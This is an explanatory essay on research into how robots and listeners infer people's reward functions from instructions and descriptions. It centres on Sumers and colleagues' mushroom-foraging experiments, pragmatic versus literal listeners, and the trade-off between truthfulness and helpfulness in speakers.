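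Suppose a robot is trying to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees someone take the pavement. Someone who isn't teaching and doesn't mind the grass is equally likely to take either route, so this choice is only weak evidence that grass is forbidden. It lowers the robot's belief that grass is allowed from 50% to about 33%. A teacher who wanted to show that grass was allowed would have walked on it, so a robot that assumes it is being taught will conclude that grass is forbidden. That conclusion is unjustified if the person was just walking home.

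Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it never does better than a robot that fails to notice a teacher, and usually does worse. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, responds as well as possible to someone who isn't, so with that person it does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher. If the person then starts to teach in a way that helps the literal robot, the robot does at least as well as before. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot that wrongly expects one.

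Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids of coloured tiles. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn the learner's points too. With this second group, the robot that expected a teacher did slightly worse than the literal robot, although in theory it should have done best. The difference was not statistically significant. One reason for the result is that about 30% of this group fitted the non-teaching model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90%, while the literal robot was hardly affected. This accounted for only some of the gap, and they suspect that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified.

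A better model of people doesn't always help a robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan gave a robot a model that mixed teaching with non-teaching. The model predicted people's behaviour much more accurately, but the robot's inferences did not improve. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can predict what people do more accurately and still be worse for working out what they want.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They show that under a smoothness condition that many ordinary biases satisfy, the error in the inferred reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but their worst case requires a person whose biases show up at exactly the actions the robot happens to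 observe. Their guarantee is hard to apply to a single utterance because it assumes enough data to single out one best reward function, which an utterance like "Take the spotted red one" doesn't provide.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a reply to Milli and Dragan, argues that a robot can also go wrong by assuming too little teaching. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and the robot doesn't know which one the person wants. The first shape needs the next block on the side, while the second can be built equally well with the block on the side or on top. If the person puts it on the side, a robot that assumes the person is not teaching can raise its belief in the first shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), so a belief of 30% rises to at most 46%. The robot then builds the second shape, and the person could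 not have prevented this by placing that block differently.

A person building one of two shapes might put a block on the side, which fits both shapes, when a block on top would fit only the second. A pragmatic robot, which expects to be taught, infers that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top to make this clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that pragmatic robots respond more readily to people, even when the robots' model of the person is inaccurate, and that this makes them easier to correct. The proof covers tasks in which the person can signal each goal with a different action.

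Both arguments can be right. A robot that draws strong conclusions from small cues is easier to steer, but also easier to mislead when the cues mean nothing. In the two-mushroom patch, a listener who assumes a horizon of one stays at 50% even when the speaker is trying to tell it about spots. A listener who assumes a horizon of two becomes 93% sure that blue is bad after hearing "blue is −2". But a speaker with a horizon of one would say this a third of the time even if only spots mattered.

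### Inferring the horizon from the kind of utterance

Sumers and colleagues' solution is a listener who doesn't commit to a horizon. This latent-horizon listener considers every combination of reward function and horizon, asks how likely each would have made the utterance, and then adds up the results over the horizons:

L(w | u, s) ∝ Σ S(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w),

where the sum runs over the possible values of H, and P(H) is the probability the listener gave to each beforehand. In the simulations, the listener started by treating horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 as equally likely.

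The sum also accounts for the evidence that the utterance gives about the horizon. Suppose that horizons of one and two are equally likely at first in the two-mushroom patch. A speaker with a horizon of one gives the instruction 34% of the time, while a speaker with a horizon of two gives it about 13% of the time, averaging over the two reward functions. A listener who hears the instruction is therefore 73% sure that the horizon is one. If the listener hears "spotted is +2" instead, that probability is 44%.

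The next table shows how sure three pragmatic listeners would be that spots are good.

| | Assumes H = 1 | Assumes H = 2 | Infers H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Take the spotted red one"** | 50% | 59% | 52% |
| **"Spotted is +2"** | 50% | 92% | 74% |

The latent-horizon listener hardly generalises from the instruction, which it takes to be mostly about the present patch. It generalises a good deal from the description, though less than a listener who is certain that the speaker was thinking ahead. Sumers and colleagues show the same pattern with the full set of reward functions, using an instruction and a description that both point to a spotted red mushroom. Their listener infers a short horizon from the instruction and a longer one from the description, which also leads it to infer that spots in particular are valuable.

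In this example, an instruction is stronger evidence about the speaker's horizon than a description is. A speaker who thinks ahead seldom gives an instruction, but with so few mushrooms in view, even a speaker with a horizon of one will often use a description. In larger patches, short-horizon speakers rely more on instructions, so a description should be the stronger evidence.

In Sumers and colleagues' simulations, the latent-horizon listener drew more cautious conclusions than a listener who knew the horizon, but it avoided the losses that came from assuming too long a horizon. This was a fairly easy test, since the simulated speaker followed the listener's model exactly except in the one respect the listener was trying to infer. Milli and Dragan's robot had trouble with real people, whose behaviour differed from its model in unknown ways, and it did no better when it allowed for both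 kinds of person. The latent-horizon listener may have an easier task because speakers can choose between two visibly different kinds of utterance, while people in the tile experiment could only move around a grid. It also beat the literal listener on utterances from human speakers, mainly by learning more from their instructions.

Jeon and colleagues had already suggested that a person's choice of feedback type is informative. In one of their simulations, a person could correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. On one map, every possible correction led through lava, so switching off was the better choice. A robot that also considered the rejected option of correcting the path became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that considered only the switching off. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative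 did much worse. Jeon and colleagues advise against treating the choice as informative if a person seems to be choosing poorly between types. Similarly, if a speaker gives orders purely out of habit, a listener who relies on the difference between instructions and descriptions risks taking general advice to be about the present patch only.

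## What do people say, and how well does it carry over?

A listener can infer the horizon from the kind of utterance only if speakers instruct more at short horizons and describe more at long ones. In the workshop paper, Sumers and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated speakers and called for behavioural data. They reported an experiment with people later in 2022.

### Guides and tourists

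Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to play a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. Each guide advised 28 tourists, with one utterance per tourist. The guide could see the patch the tourist was about to pick from and an itinerary showing how many more patches the tourist would visit without the guide. That number was zero, one or three, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4 patches, counting the current one.

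Guides chose from drop-down menus that offered nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The researchers cut the descriptions from the model's 30 so that choosing one would take about as much effort as choosing an instruction. They removed those about the two features worth nothing (red and solid) and those that gave a feature a value of 0. Guides never found out how their tourists had done, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help.

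*How to talk so your robot will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, describes the procedure more fully. The researchers divided the 84 possible patches into three sets of 28 and gave each guide one set. They varied which features had which values between guides, in case people pay more attention to colour than to texture, then translated the answers back to the standard table. Guides first had to pass a quiz on the feature values, and they could bring up the full table at any time. Eight extra tourists served as attention checks. For these, the guide had to describe spots or stripes and choose between +1 and −1, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who chose the true value fewer than seven times. This left 99 guides and 2,772 utterances.

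### What the guides chose

Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who were visiting a single patch, and mostly gave descriptions to the others. In total, they gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions.

Sumers and colleagues tested the shift by comparing how often guides chose each utterance at neighbouring horizons. The choices differed greatly between horizons of one and two (χ²(26, 1856) = 336.1, p < .001), but only slightly between two and four (χ²(26, 1833) = 40.3, p = .04). The 26 in each result is the test's degrees of freedom, which is roughly the χ² value expected if the horizon made no difference. The first result is about 13 times that value, and the second about one and a half times.

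The second result is weak evidence that guides kept moving towards descriptions. The test must have compared individual utterances, because a test of only the two types would have one degree of freedom. Guides could therefore have changed which descriptions they chose without choosing more of them. The test also treats every utterance as independent, although each guide contributed 28. But the model doesn't predict a large change here either, since descriptions are already the better choice in most patches at a horizon of two.

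The sample sizes in the two tests imply that guides gave 939 of the utterances to one-patch tourists. Even if all of those were instructions, guides gave at least 264 instructions to tourists who would go on to other patches. A nearly perfect speaker would seldom do this at a horizon of two and never at four. To fit the guides' behaviour, the researchers lowered the speaker's β from 10 to 3. If one utterance brings 0.3 more reward per choice than another, the speaker is about 20 times as likely to choose it when β is 10, and about two and a half times as likely when β is 3.

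The paper's main text reports that 96 of the 99 guides used both instructions and descriptions, but the appendix to the earlier version counts 93, plus three guides who only instructed and three who only described. The appendix figures add up to 99, so 93 is probably right, and the main text may have subtracted only one of the two groups of three. Either way, most guides had no fixed habit of instructing or describing. Guides differed considerably in how often they instructed, but nearly all described more as the horizon grew.

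When guides gave instructions, they almost always named a mushroom with a positive value. They nearly always chose true descriptions, even where the model's speaker would have exaggerated.

### How well their words carried over

The next step was to give all 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners and calculate the future utility of each utterance. For comparison, a listener who guessed would earn 0, one who heard "green is +2" and took it literally would earn 1.28, and one who knew the whole table would earn 1.75. Sumers and colleagues obtained these averages:

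| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| **Literal** | 0.79 |
| **Pragmatic, assumes H = 1** | 0.83 |
| **Pragmatic, assumes H = 4** | 0.91 |
| **Pragmatic, knows H** | 0.93 |
| **Pragmatic, infers H** | 0.94 |

Every pragmatic listener did better than the literal one. The largest improvement, 0.15 per choice, raised the listener's share of the possible reward from 45% to 54%. After a single utterance from an ordinary person, even the best listener was still well short of knowing the table. One reason is that a third of the utterances were for tourists with no later patches, so those guides had no reason to choose words that would carry over to later patches. The score measures how much a listener can learn about the guide's values, which isn't quite the same as how helpful the guide was.

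The literal listener's future reward was lowest for utterances at a horizon of one and rose as the horizon lengthened. This fits Sumers and colleagues' earlier proof that the future utility of an ideal speaker's utterances cannot fall as the speaker gives more weight to later patches. The pragmatic listeners' gain over the literal listener was largest at short horizons, as in the simulations.

More surprisingly, the latent-horizon listener did slightly better than the listener who knew the itinerary, by about 0.01 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.017). In theory, knowing the true horizon should help. The researchers' explanation is that guides didn't follow the model exactly, even when the experiment set their horizon. For instance, a guide might tell a tourist with only one patch to visit what green is worth. A listener who knows the itinerary will assume the description is about that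 patch, while a listener who relies on the words can infer that the guide was speaking more generally.

Milli and Dragan advise assuming that people are not teaching. Among the fixed-horizon listeners, the one that assumes a horizon of one comes closest to following this advice, because it expects the speaker to care only about the present patch. With these guides, that cautious assumption earned 0.11 less than the latent-horizon listener, while assuming a horizon of four earned only about 0.03 less. The cautious listener probably did badly because more than half the utterances were descriptions. In the two-mushroom example, a listener that assumed a horizon of one learned nothing from the description "spotted is +2".

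These averages may understate the danger of assuming too long a horizon. In the earlier simulations, that mistake led to poor results when the speaker was thinking of a single patch. Only a third of the tourists in the experiment had a single patch to visit, and good results for the other tourists could make up for losses in that group.

### Are instructions only about the present?

The overall gain of 0.15 combines two very different results. When Sumers and colleagues separated the utterances by type, the latent-horizon listener earned 0.42 more per choice than the literal one on instructions, but 0.07 less on descriptions. It did worse on descriptions because the model assumes that speakers may exaggerate. Given "spotted is +1", the listener therefore allows that the true value may be different, even though guides nearly always told the truth.

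Pragmatic inference improves the results for instructions enough that they carry over about as well as descriptions. About 43% of the instructions named the spotted green mushroom, and nearly all the others named a mushroom worth +1 or +2. By the v/4 rule, a literal listener would have earned between 0.47 and 0.61 from the average instruction. Since the literal average over all utterances was 0.79, the listener must have earned between 0.93 and 1.04 from the average description. A pragmatic listener would have earned more from the average instruction, between 0.89 and 1.03, and less from the average description, between 0.86 and 0.97.

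To see where the extra reward comes from, suppose that a guide says "take the spotted green one", and that the listener assumes guides always name the best mushroom in view, picking at random if there is a tie. This is simpler than the full pragmatic listener, who also considers the descriptions that the guide could have used. What the listener learns depends on the other mushrooms in the patch:

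| Other mushrooms in the patch | What the listener now expects | Future reward if literal | Future reward if pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solid red, striped blue** | Green and spotted 0.85 each, the other four features −0.42 each | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| **Solid green, striped green** | Spotted 1.2, solid and striped −0.6 each, all colours 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the first patch, the named mushroom differs from its neighbours in both colour and texture, so the listener learns that its two features are probably worth more than theirs, but not how much each contributes. The listener can still rank all nine mushrooms, with the spotted green one first, then the four that share one feature with it, then the four that share none. If a later patch has no spotted green mushroom, the listener takes the nearest match instead of guessing. The instruction is then worth 1.34, slightly more than "green is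 +2" is worth to a literal listener.

In the second patch, all three mushrooms are green, so the listener can't learn anything about colour from the instruction. The pragmatic listener learns that spots are the best texture and afterwards takes any spotted mushroom, including the spotted blue one, which is worth −1. It does a little worse than the literal listener, which takes a spotted green mushroom whenever it sees one. The average gain of 0.42 suggests that patches with varied mushrooms influenced the result more than patches like this.

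Sumers and colleagues also prove that an instruction can be equivalent to a demonstration. If a speaker has a horizon of one and can only name mushrooms that are in the patch, a listener learns exactly the same thing from hearing "take the spotted green one" as from watching the speaker pick it. Researchers have long inferred reward functions from people's choices, so instructions should also contain some general information.

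The claim that instructions are local is therefore true of the literal listener, but much less true of a listener who asks why the speaker gave the instruction. This affects the advice to speakers too. The model's speaker switches from instructions to descriptions because it expects the listener to take it literally. A speaker who knew that the listener would draw inferences from an instruction would have less reason to switch.

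Two features of the experiment limit how far this conclusion generalizes. The listener had information about which mushrooms the guide had been looking at, and couldn't have told the two patches in the table apart without it. Guides also chose when to instruct, so the instructions and descriptions come from different mixtures of patches and horizons. Randomly assigning guides to instruct or describe would make the comparison fairer.

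### Combining words with experience

So far the listener has had only one utterance to learn from. A real forager would also taste the mushrooms, and could eventually learn the table without help. To test whether the guides' words were still useful to such a learner, Sumers and colleagues gave the listeners' inferences to agents that learned from their own choices by Thompson sampling.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, present the method as a way to manage the bandit player's trade-off between trying new options and using the best one found so far. In the mushroom task, the learner repeats four steps:

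1. Draw one complete table of feature values at random, with more probable tables more likely to come up.
2. Take the mushroom that would be best if that table were true.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the probabilities of the tables.

The learner thus takes each mushroom with the probability that it is the best one available, which is how *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the method. If the learner thinks there is a 30% chance that the solid red mushroom is the best in the patch, it takes that mushroom 30% of the time. The learner therefore tries many mushrooms while it is uncertain and mostly takes the one it believes is best once it is confident. The method is still in use, and *Ballad* (2026) describes applying it to choose between language models, where models with uncertain performance get tried more often.

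The researchers made learning from experience fairly easy. Each reward was the mushroom's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. To combine this experience with a guide's utterance, the learner drew at least 100 candidate tables based on what it had learned from its own choices. It then weighted each table by how probable the pragmatic listener considered it after hearing the utterance, and picked one to act on. The literal learner used descriptions similarly. Given an instruction, it took the named mushroom whenever the patch contained it, and otherwise used ordinary Thompson sampling.

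Each learner made 25 choices, and the researchers ran five simulations for every utterance. They measured regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best mushroom. Guessing all 25 times would give a regret of about 44.

| Learner | Regret after 25 choices | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **No utterance** | 12.14 | |
| **Literal** | 10.23 | 16% |
| **Pragmatic, assumes H = 1** | 9.76 | 20% |
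| **Pragmatic, assumes H = 4** | 9.67 | 20% |
| **Pragmatic, infers H** | 9.55 | 21% |
| **Pragmatic, knows H** | 9.42 | 22% |

One utterance from a guide therefore saved the learner between 1.9 and 2.7 points, roughly what a perfect forager earns from one or two patches. The saving is modest because the learner could find out so much on its own. Sumers and colleagues call the simulation's settings arbitrary and note that noisier rewards would make the utterance more valuable by comparison.

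The two best learners have switched order, and the one who knows the horizon is now ahead. The researchers think this is because a listener who has to infer the horizon is less certain about the rewards. That uncertainty made no difference in the earlier test, where listeners chose mushrooms by expected value alone, but in Thompson sampling it leads to more experiments, some of which turn out badly. The difference of 0.12 is tiny, though. A learner's regret for the same utterance typically varied by nearly 5 points between runs, and the difference is statistically significant (p = .03) only because each learner had 13,860 runs.

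### Why obeying literally stops helping

At first, the literal learner did better than the learner with no utterance, because an instruction usually directed it to a good mushroom. Later its advantage stopped growing. In 57% of the instructions, the guide named something other than the spotted green mushroom, which is the best of all nine. A literal learner told to take the solid green mushroom has to keep taking it, even after learning from experience that the spotted green one next to it is worth more.

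If a learner knows the whole table but still obeys the guide, its loss depends on which mushroom the guide named. Obeying "Take the solid green one" loses 1 point in each of the seven patches, out of 84, that also contain the spotted green mushroom. That averages about 0.08 points per choice, or 2 points over 25 choices. Obeying "Take the spotted red one" loses points whenever a spotted green or solid green mushroom is also present. The average loss is about 0.24 points per choice, or 6 points over 25 choices, which is half the total regret of a learner who had no help. The obedient learner keeps losing points at these rates, while a learner who isn't bound by an instruction can eventually bring its loss per choice close to zero.

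The guides who gave these instructions weren't making a mistake. The spotted green mushroom appears in only a third of patches, so a guide who always named the best mushroom in view would name a different one about 67% of the time. The actual figure was 57%, which suggests that guides either gave instructions more often when the spotted green mushroom was there or sometimes named it when it wasn't. They were also advising tourists who would visit at most four patches. The literal learner went wrong by treating advice about one patch as an instruction for all 25 patches.

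Sumers and colleagues suggest that a learner could follow instructions closely at first and gradually give more weight to its own beliefs. They did not test this, but the pragmatic learners already do something similar, treating the instruction from the start as evidence that experience can outweigh. These learners' lower regret is an argument against rigid obedience, not against obedience in general.

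### How far to trust the experiment

Sumers and colleagues chose β = 3 for the speaker because it gave the known-horizon and latent-horizon listeners their best results on the same utterances they then used to compare all the listeners. This can make a model look better than it would on new data. It probably made little difference to the main result here, because those two listeners earned at least 0.85 at every value tried (the whole numbers from 1 to 10), compared with 0.79 for the literal listener. The ranking of the two is less secure. The known-horizon listener was ahead at β = 1, they were about level at 2, and the latent-horizon listener led by 0.01 or 0.02 from 3 upwards. The researchers did not tune β for the listeners who assumed a fixed horizon, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage.

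The statistical tests on future reward also treat the 2,772 utterances as independent, although they came from 99 people with their own habits, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. An advantage of 0.15 over the literal listener would very likely remain under a stricter test, but one of 0.01 over the known-horizon listener might not.

The menus are a more serious limitation. Guides clicked either "Instruct Them" or "Teach Them" before choosing their words, and they had read in the training pages that teaching gives tourists general information and that tourists would visit the later patches without them. A guide could have matched "teach" with a longer itinerary without thinking about rewards. The switch between the two types is therefore weaker evidence for the model than an unprompted switch would be.

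The menus also made descriptions unusually good. Ordinary speakers rarely attach a number to a feature, and they sometimes describe features that don't matter. The researchers removed red and solid, so every true description on the menu was useful. Picking one of the four true descriptions at random would have given a literal listener an average future reward of 0.81, slightly more than the 0.79 that the guides' actual choices earned.

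People say different things when they can type whatever they like. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player knew what the shapes were worth and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. An automatic classifier found evaluations such as "good job" in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and statements about what the learner should have done in only 6%. In the mushroom experiment, 43% of the utterances were instructions.

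Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Players in the chat game spoke after the learner had acted, so they had something to praise, while the guides spoke beforehand. Each round of the chat game also had 124 possible sets of objects to collect, and Sumers and colleagues point out that specifying the best set in words is harder than saying which features are good. Naming one of three mushrooms from a menu is much easier. The share of instructions in the mushroom experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often people instruct elsewhere. Teachers in the chat game did adapt to the learner, though in a different way. They began with descriptions and turned to praise as the learner improved.

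In both experiments, the researchers assigned the values. The guides could open the whole table with a click and had passed a quiz on it, so the listeners were recovering six numbers that the speaker knew exactly. People who talk about their own preferences may be unsure of them, or may not have noticed which features they respond to. People also care about different things. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chef who wants mushrooms that taste good and a collector who wants ones that look exotic. All 99 guides worked from the same six numbers, although the colours and textures attached to them varied.

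The experiment also used only patches of three mushrooms. The model predicts that guides would instruct more often in larger patches. A test of that prediction would be harder to pass by matching the word "teach" to a long itinerary.

Peng and colleagues provide some evidence from outside this small world, using a version of the mushroom task with colours, shapes and weights, and a task about booking flights. They asked people which of two options they preferred, a common way of training AI systems, but also asked them to compare the individual features and say which ones had mattered. If someone mentioned only colour and shape, the learner treated weight as irrelevant and created extra training examples by swapping the weights of the two mushrooms. The learner then needed fewer comparisons to work out the reward function, and in a study with people the extra questions did not significantly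 increase the effort required.

Pragmatic inference therefore helped with descriptions in that study but did slight harm in the 2022 experiment. But the questions were different. Peng and colleagues asked people directly which features mattered, so leaving one out was good evidence that it didn't matter. In the 2022 experiment, a guide could choose only one description and had to leave out features that mattered a great deal.

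## Must a useful description be true?

The guides who described features nearly always told the truth, but the model of the speaker doesn't explain why. In the model, the speaker cares only about the listener's reward, and a false description can lead to a higher reward than a true one.

In the earlier patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3), a literal listener earns 0.77 after hearing the true description "spotted is +1" and 0.99 after hearing the false description "spotted is +2". The exaggeration also helps more in later patches, where the listener earns an average of 0.64, compared with 0.56 after the true description. A speaker choosing between these two descriptions would therefore exaggerate at every horizon.

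Exaggeration helps because the softmax listener chooses partly at random, and a bigger number makes its choices less random. A listener who always took the mushroom that seemed best would act the same way after either sentence. But some falsehoods would help even that listener. Suppose the patch holds a solid red mushroom (worth 0), a spotted blue one (−1) and a striped red one (−1). No true description of a single feature singles out the solid red one, and the best of them, "blue is −2", earns −0.50 on average. "Solid is +2" is false, but it leads the listener to the solid red mushroom and earns about 0. It doesn't help in other patches, because solid mushrooms are worth no more than others on average. If the listener will choose from even one more patch, "blue is −2" is more useful, earning an average of 0.23 per choice compared with about 0 for "solid is +2".

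An exaggeration that seems harmless can lead to a worse choice when the listener has other information. Suppose the listener already knows that green is worth +2 and must choose between a spotted red mushroom and a solid green one. If the speaker truthfully says that spotted is worth +1, the listener picks the better green mushroom 95% of the time. If the speaker says +2, the two look equally good and the listener picks at random. The model leaves out this harm because its listener hears only one utterance and knows nothing else.

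### Three things a speaker might want

Sumers and colleagues first encountered this problem in their 2021 paper, which compared three speakers with different aims. They illustrate the difference with a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who only wants the friend to know more about the world could just as well mention a passing cloud as an oncoming car. A speaker who wants the friend to do one particular thing might say "Cross after that car passes!" A third speaker might say "Look both ways!", which leaves the decision to the friend and also helps at the next street.

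The three speakers score an utterance u as follows:

- **Belief speaker:** U(u) = log P(w | u)
- **Action speaker:** U(u) = log P(a* | u)
- **Combined speaker:** U(u) = Σ P(a | u) · R(a)

w is the true table of feature values, a* is the best option in view, and the sum runs over all the options in view. The belief speaker wants the listener to believe that the true table is likely. The action speaker picks the best option in advance and wants the listener to take it. Sumers and colleagues compare this to imperative language. The combined speaker influences the listener's beliefs but scores them by the reward they lead to. Its utility equals the present utility in the later papers.

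The belief speaker scores every true description equally, at log(1/3,125), because each one leaves the literal listener with 3,125 equally likely tables. A false description rules out the true table and scores log(0), or minus infinity. The belief speaker therefore never says anything false, but when a patch contains nothing green, it scores a true description of green as highly as one that helps the listener.

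### Why Lewis's games could not separate them

Much of the earlier work on communication used a kind of game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker knows the state of the world and sends a signal, and the listener then chooses an action. Only one action, the right one, earns a reward. In one game of this kind, the speaker names an object and the listener picks it out.

In such a game, only one action earns a reward, and knowing the state of the world is the same as knowing which action that is. A signal that makes the true state seem more likely also makes the listener more likely to choose the right action, which raises the expected reward. All three speakers therefore rank the signals in the same order. When Sumers and colleagues simulated a game with one valuable target and two worthless distractors, all three speakers always told the truth and led the listener to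 the target half the time.

To separate the speakers, the researchers needed options with graded values, so they combined Lewis's game with a contextual bandit and called the result signaling bandits. In this game, a description can be true but useless, or false but useful. The mushroom task is one example, and the 2021 version used coloured shapes with the same six feature values.

### What the three speakers said

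Sumers and colleagues simulated each speaker on all 84 sets of three options, letting it choose from the 30 descriptions. They then repeated the simulation with all nine options visible, and used sets of three to test what the listener had learned.

| Speaker | Options in view | True descriptions | Reward in view | Reward in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | 3 | 100% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
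| **Action** | 3 | 33% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| **Combined** | 3 | 36% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| **Action** | 9 | 44% | | 0.748 |
| **Combined** | 9 | 53% | | 0.949 |

With three options in view, the two speakers who cared about actions earned more than twice as much as the belief speaker in the immediate choice. But what they said was slightly less useful in other situations than random true descriptions.

The action and combined speakers differ in how they treat options other than the best one. In one patch, the action speaker got the listener to take the best option, a red circle, 74% of the time, compared with 63% for the combined speaker. The combined speaker still earned more, 0.482 against 0.456, because it also steered the listener away from a very bad blue square.

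Some of the false statements in the table were random errors, because the researchers had made the speakers imprecise. A speaker choosing at random among the 30 descriptions, six of which are true, would tell the truth 20% of the time. To remove these errors, the researchers also simulated speakers who always choose the highest-scoring utterance. With three options in view, the action speaker was then truthful 46% of the time and the combined speaker 49%, so each deliberately said something false about half the time. With all nine options in view, the combined speaker always said "green is +2", which is true, while the action speaker still exaggerated half the time.

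Sumers and colleagues conclude that a speaker who considers more of the listener's possible choices becomes more truthful. This holds for falsehoods like "solid is +2", which work in one patch and fail elsewhere, but less clearly for exaggeration. The combined speaker is perfectly truthful partly because green is worth +2 and the scale stops at +2. If the scale allowed "green is +3", saying it would earn about 0.01 more with all nine options in view, and a speaker who always chose the highest score would say it.

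### Honest guides and a suspicious listener

The 2022 experiment gave people a chance to exaggerate. Only their descriptions of textures properly test whether they did, because green and blue already have the most extreme values on the menu. Sumers and colleagues found that guides regularly said "spotted is +1" where "spotted is +2" would have earned the tourist more. The few false descriptions in the data include "spotted is −1", which was probably a mistake, since it would drive a tourist away from good mushrooms instead of exaggerating their value.

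The procedure may have encouraged this honesty. A guide who has just answered several questions about what spots are worth, and then clicks a button marked "Teach Them", may well feel that there is a correct number to give. The attention checks, however, would not have screened out people who exaggerate to help, since the only choices were +1 and −1 and the true one always pointed to a good mushroom.

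A small example shows how much information the pragmatic listener loses by not expecting honest descriptions. Suppose the listener knows that spots are worth either +1 or +2, with equal probability, and that every other feature is worth 0. The patch has one spotted mushroom and two others, the speaker's horizon is one, and the speaker can say "spotted is +1" or "spotted is +2". With β at 3 for both speaker and listener, a speaker who cares only about reward says "+1" 44% of the time when that is true and 37% of the time when spots are worth +2. A listener who hears "+1" is therefore only 54% sure that it is true. The listener learns almost nothing from the number because either number would lead it to pick the spotted mushroom.

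A literal listener believes whatever the guide says, and these guides nearly always told the truth. Sumers and colleagues concluded that their model of the speaker was too weak, because a listener who could count on the truth could draw stronger inferences. They suggested adding a preference for truth to the speaker's aims.

### A speaker who wants both

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) built and tested such a speaker in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*. The paper addresses an old argument about two maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 as rules that people in conversation expect each other to follow. The maxim of Quality includes the rule "Do not say what you believe to be false", and the maxim of Relation is "Be relevant". Later writers disagreed about whether both are needed. Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber argued that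 listeners expect relevance and that no separate rule of truthfulness is needed.

The 2023 paper treats truthfulness as a matter of the listener's beliefs and relevance as a matter of the listener's actions. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, restate the model in a compact form. An utterance gets a truthfulness score T(u) of +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Its relevance score is the reward that the listener can expect after hearing it, U_present(u). The speaker's utility is a weighted average of the two:

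U(u) = λ · U_present(u) + (1 − λ) · T(u).

At λ = 0 the speaker cares only about truth, and at λ = 1 only about reward. The combined speaker of 2021 is the special case λ = 1. Linglib's version also subtracts a penalty for utterances that take more effort, which is zero by default.

Replacing the belief speaker's logarithm with a score of +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one lets the speaker trade truth for reward. Under the logarithm, a false statement is infinitely bad, so no reward can make up for it. Under the new score, a speaker who switches from a true statement to a false one loses 2(1 − λ), and will do so when the extra reward is greater than 2(1 − λ)/λ. If λ is 0.55, the false statement must earn an extra 1.64 points. "Spotted is +2" gains only 0.21 over the true version in the patch at the start of this section, and "solid is +2" gains 0.50 over the best true description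 in the other patch, so a speaker with that λ will usually tell the truth in both.

Such a speaker is also much easier to understand. In the small example with two possible values for spots, if the speaker has a λ of 0.55 and the listener knows this, with everything else unchanged, hearing "spotted is +1" makes the listener 95% sure that it is true, up from 54%.

### The two experiments

Both experiments used the mushroom task with a tour guide and a tourist who knows nothing about mushrooms. The guide didn't have to consider later patches, so the only choice was between truth and usefulness.

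In the first experiment, participants chose freely from all 30 descriptions. In the second, the researchers gave them one description at a time, and participants moved a slider between saying it and staying silent, which would leave the tourist to pick at random. The researchers chose many of these descriptions to make truth and usefulness conflict. In the patch with two red mushrooms and a striped blue one, "red is +1" is false, but it raises the tourist's average from −0.67 to 0.41 by steering them away from the blue one. A true description can also do harm. If the patch holds a spotted blue mushroom (−1), a solid red one (0) and a striped green one (+1), "spotted is +1" steers the tourist towards the worst of the three, and the average falls from 0 to −0.86.

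Each experiment also had three conditions. One was neutral, one pushed participants towards truth and one pushed them towards usefulness. Linglib lists the values of λ that best fitted their choices:

| | Pushed towards truth | Neutral | Pushed towards usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free choice of description** | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| **Say it or stay silent** | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

No condition gave a λ of 0 or 1. Participants in the neutral condition cared about both aims, and even those who had been pushed towards one gave some weight to the other. Liu and colleagues' replot of the human data from the second experiment shows that people in the neutral condition became gradually more willing to say something false as it became more helpful. A strict rule against falsehood would have produced a flat line near zero.

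This seems to conflict with the behavior of the 2022 guides, who almost never said anything false. The difference probably comes from what else a guide could say. A guide who can choose from the full set of statements can nearly always find a true one that helps nearly as much as the best false one. The false "spotted is +2" gains 0.21 over the true "spotted is +1", but it gains 1.65 over saying nothing. People who avoid a small exaggeration when the truth is available may still choose a helpful falsehood over silence. The 2022 guides' truthfulness is therefore better evidence about people who have many true things to say than about people who have few.

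The fitted λ depends on how much a mushroom point matters, because relevance is scored in points while truthfulness is fixed at ±1. If every point were worth ten times as much and the listener chose just as well, "solid is +2" would score 5 more on relevance than the best true description, and the speaker with a λ of 0.55 would lie. A λ estimated from the mushroom task therefore can't be applied directly to advice about medicines or money. The neutral λ also moved from 0.55 to 0.75 between two versions of the same task, so it isn't a fixed trait of the participants.

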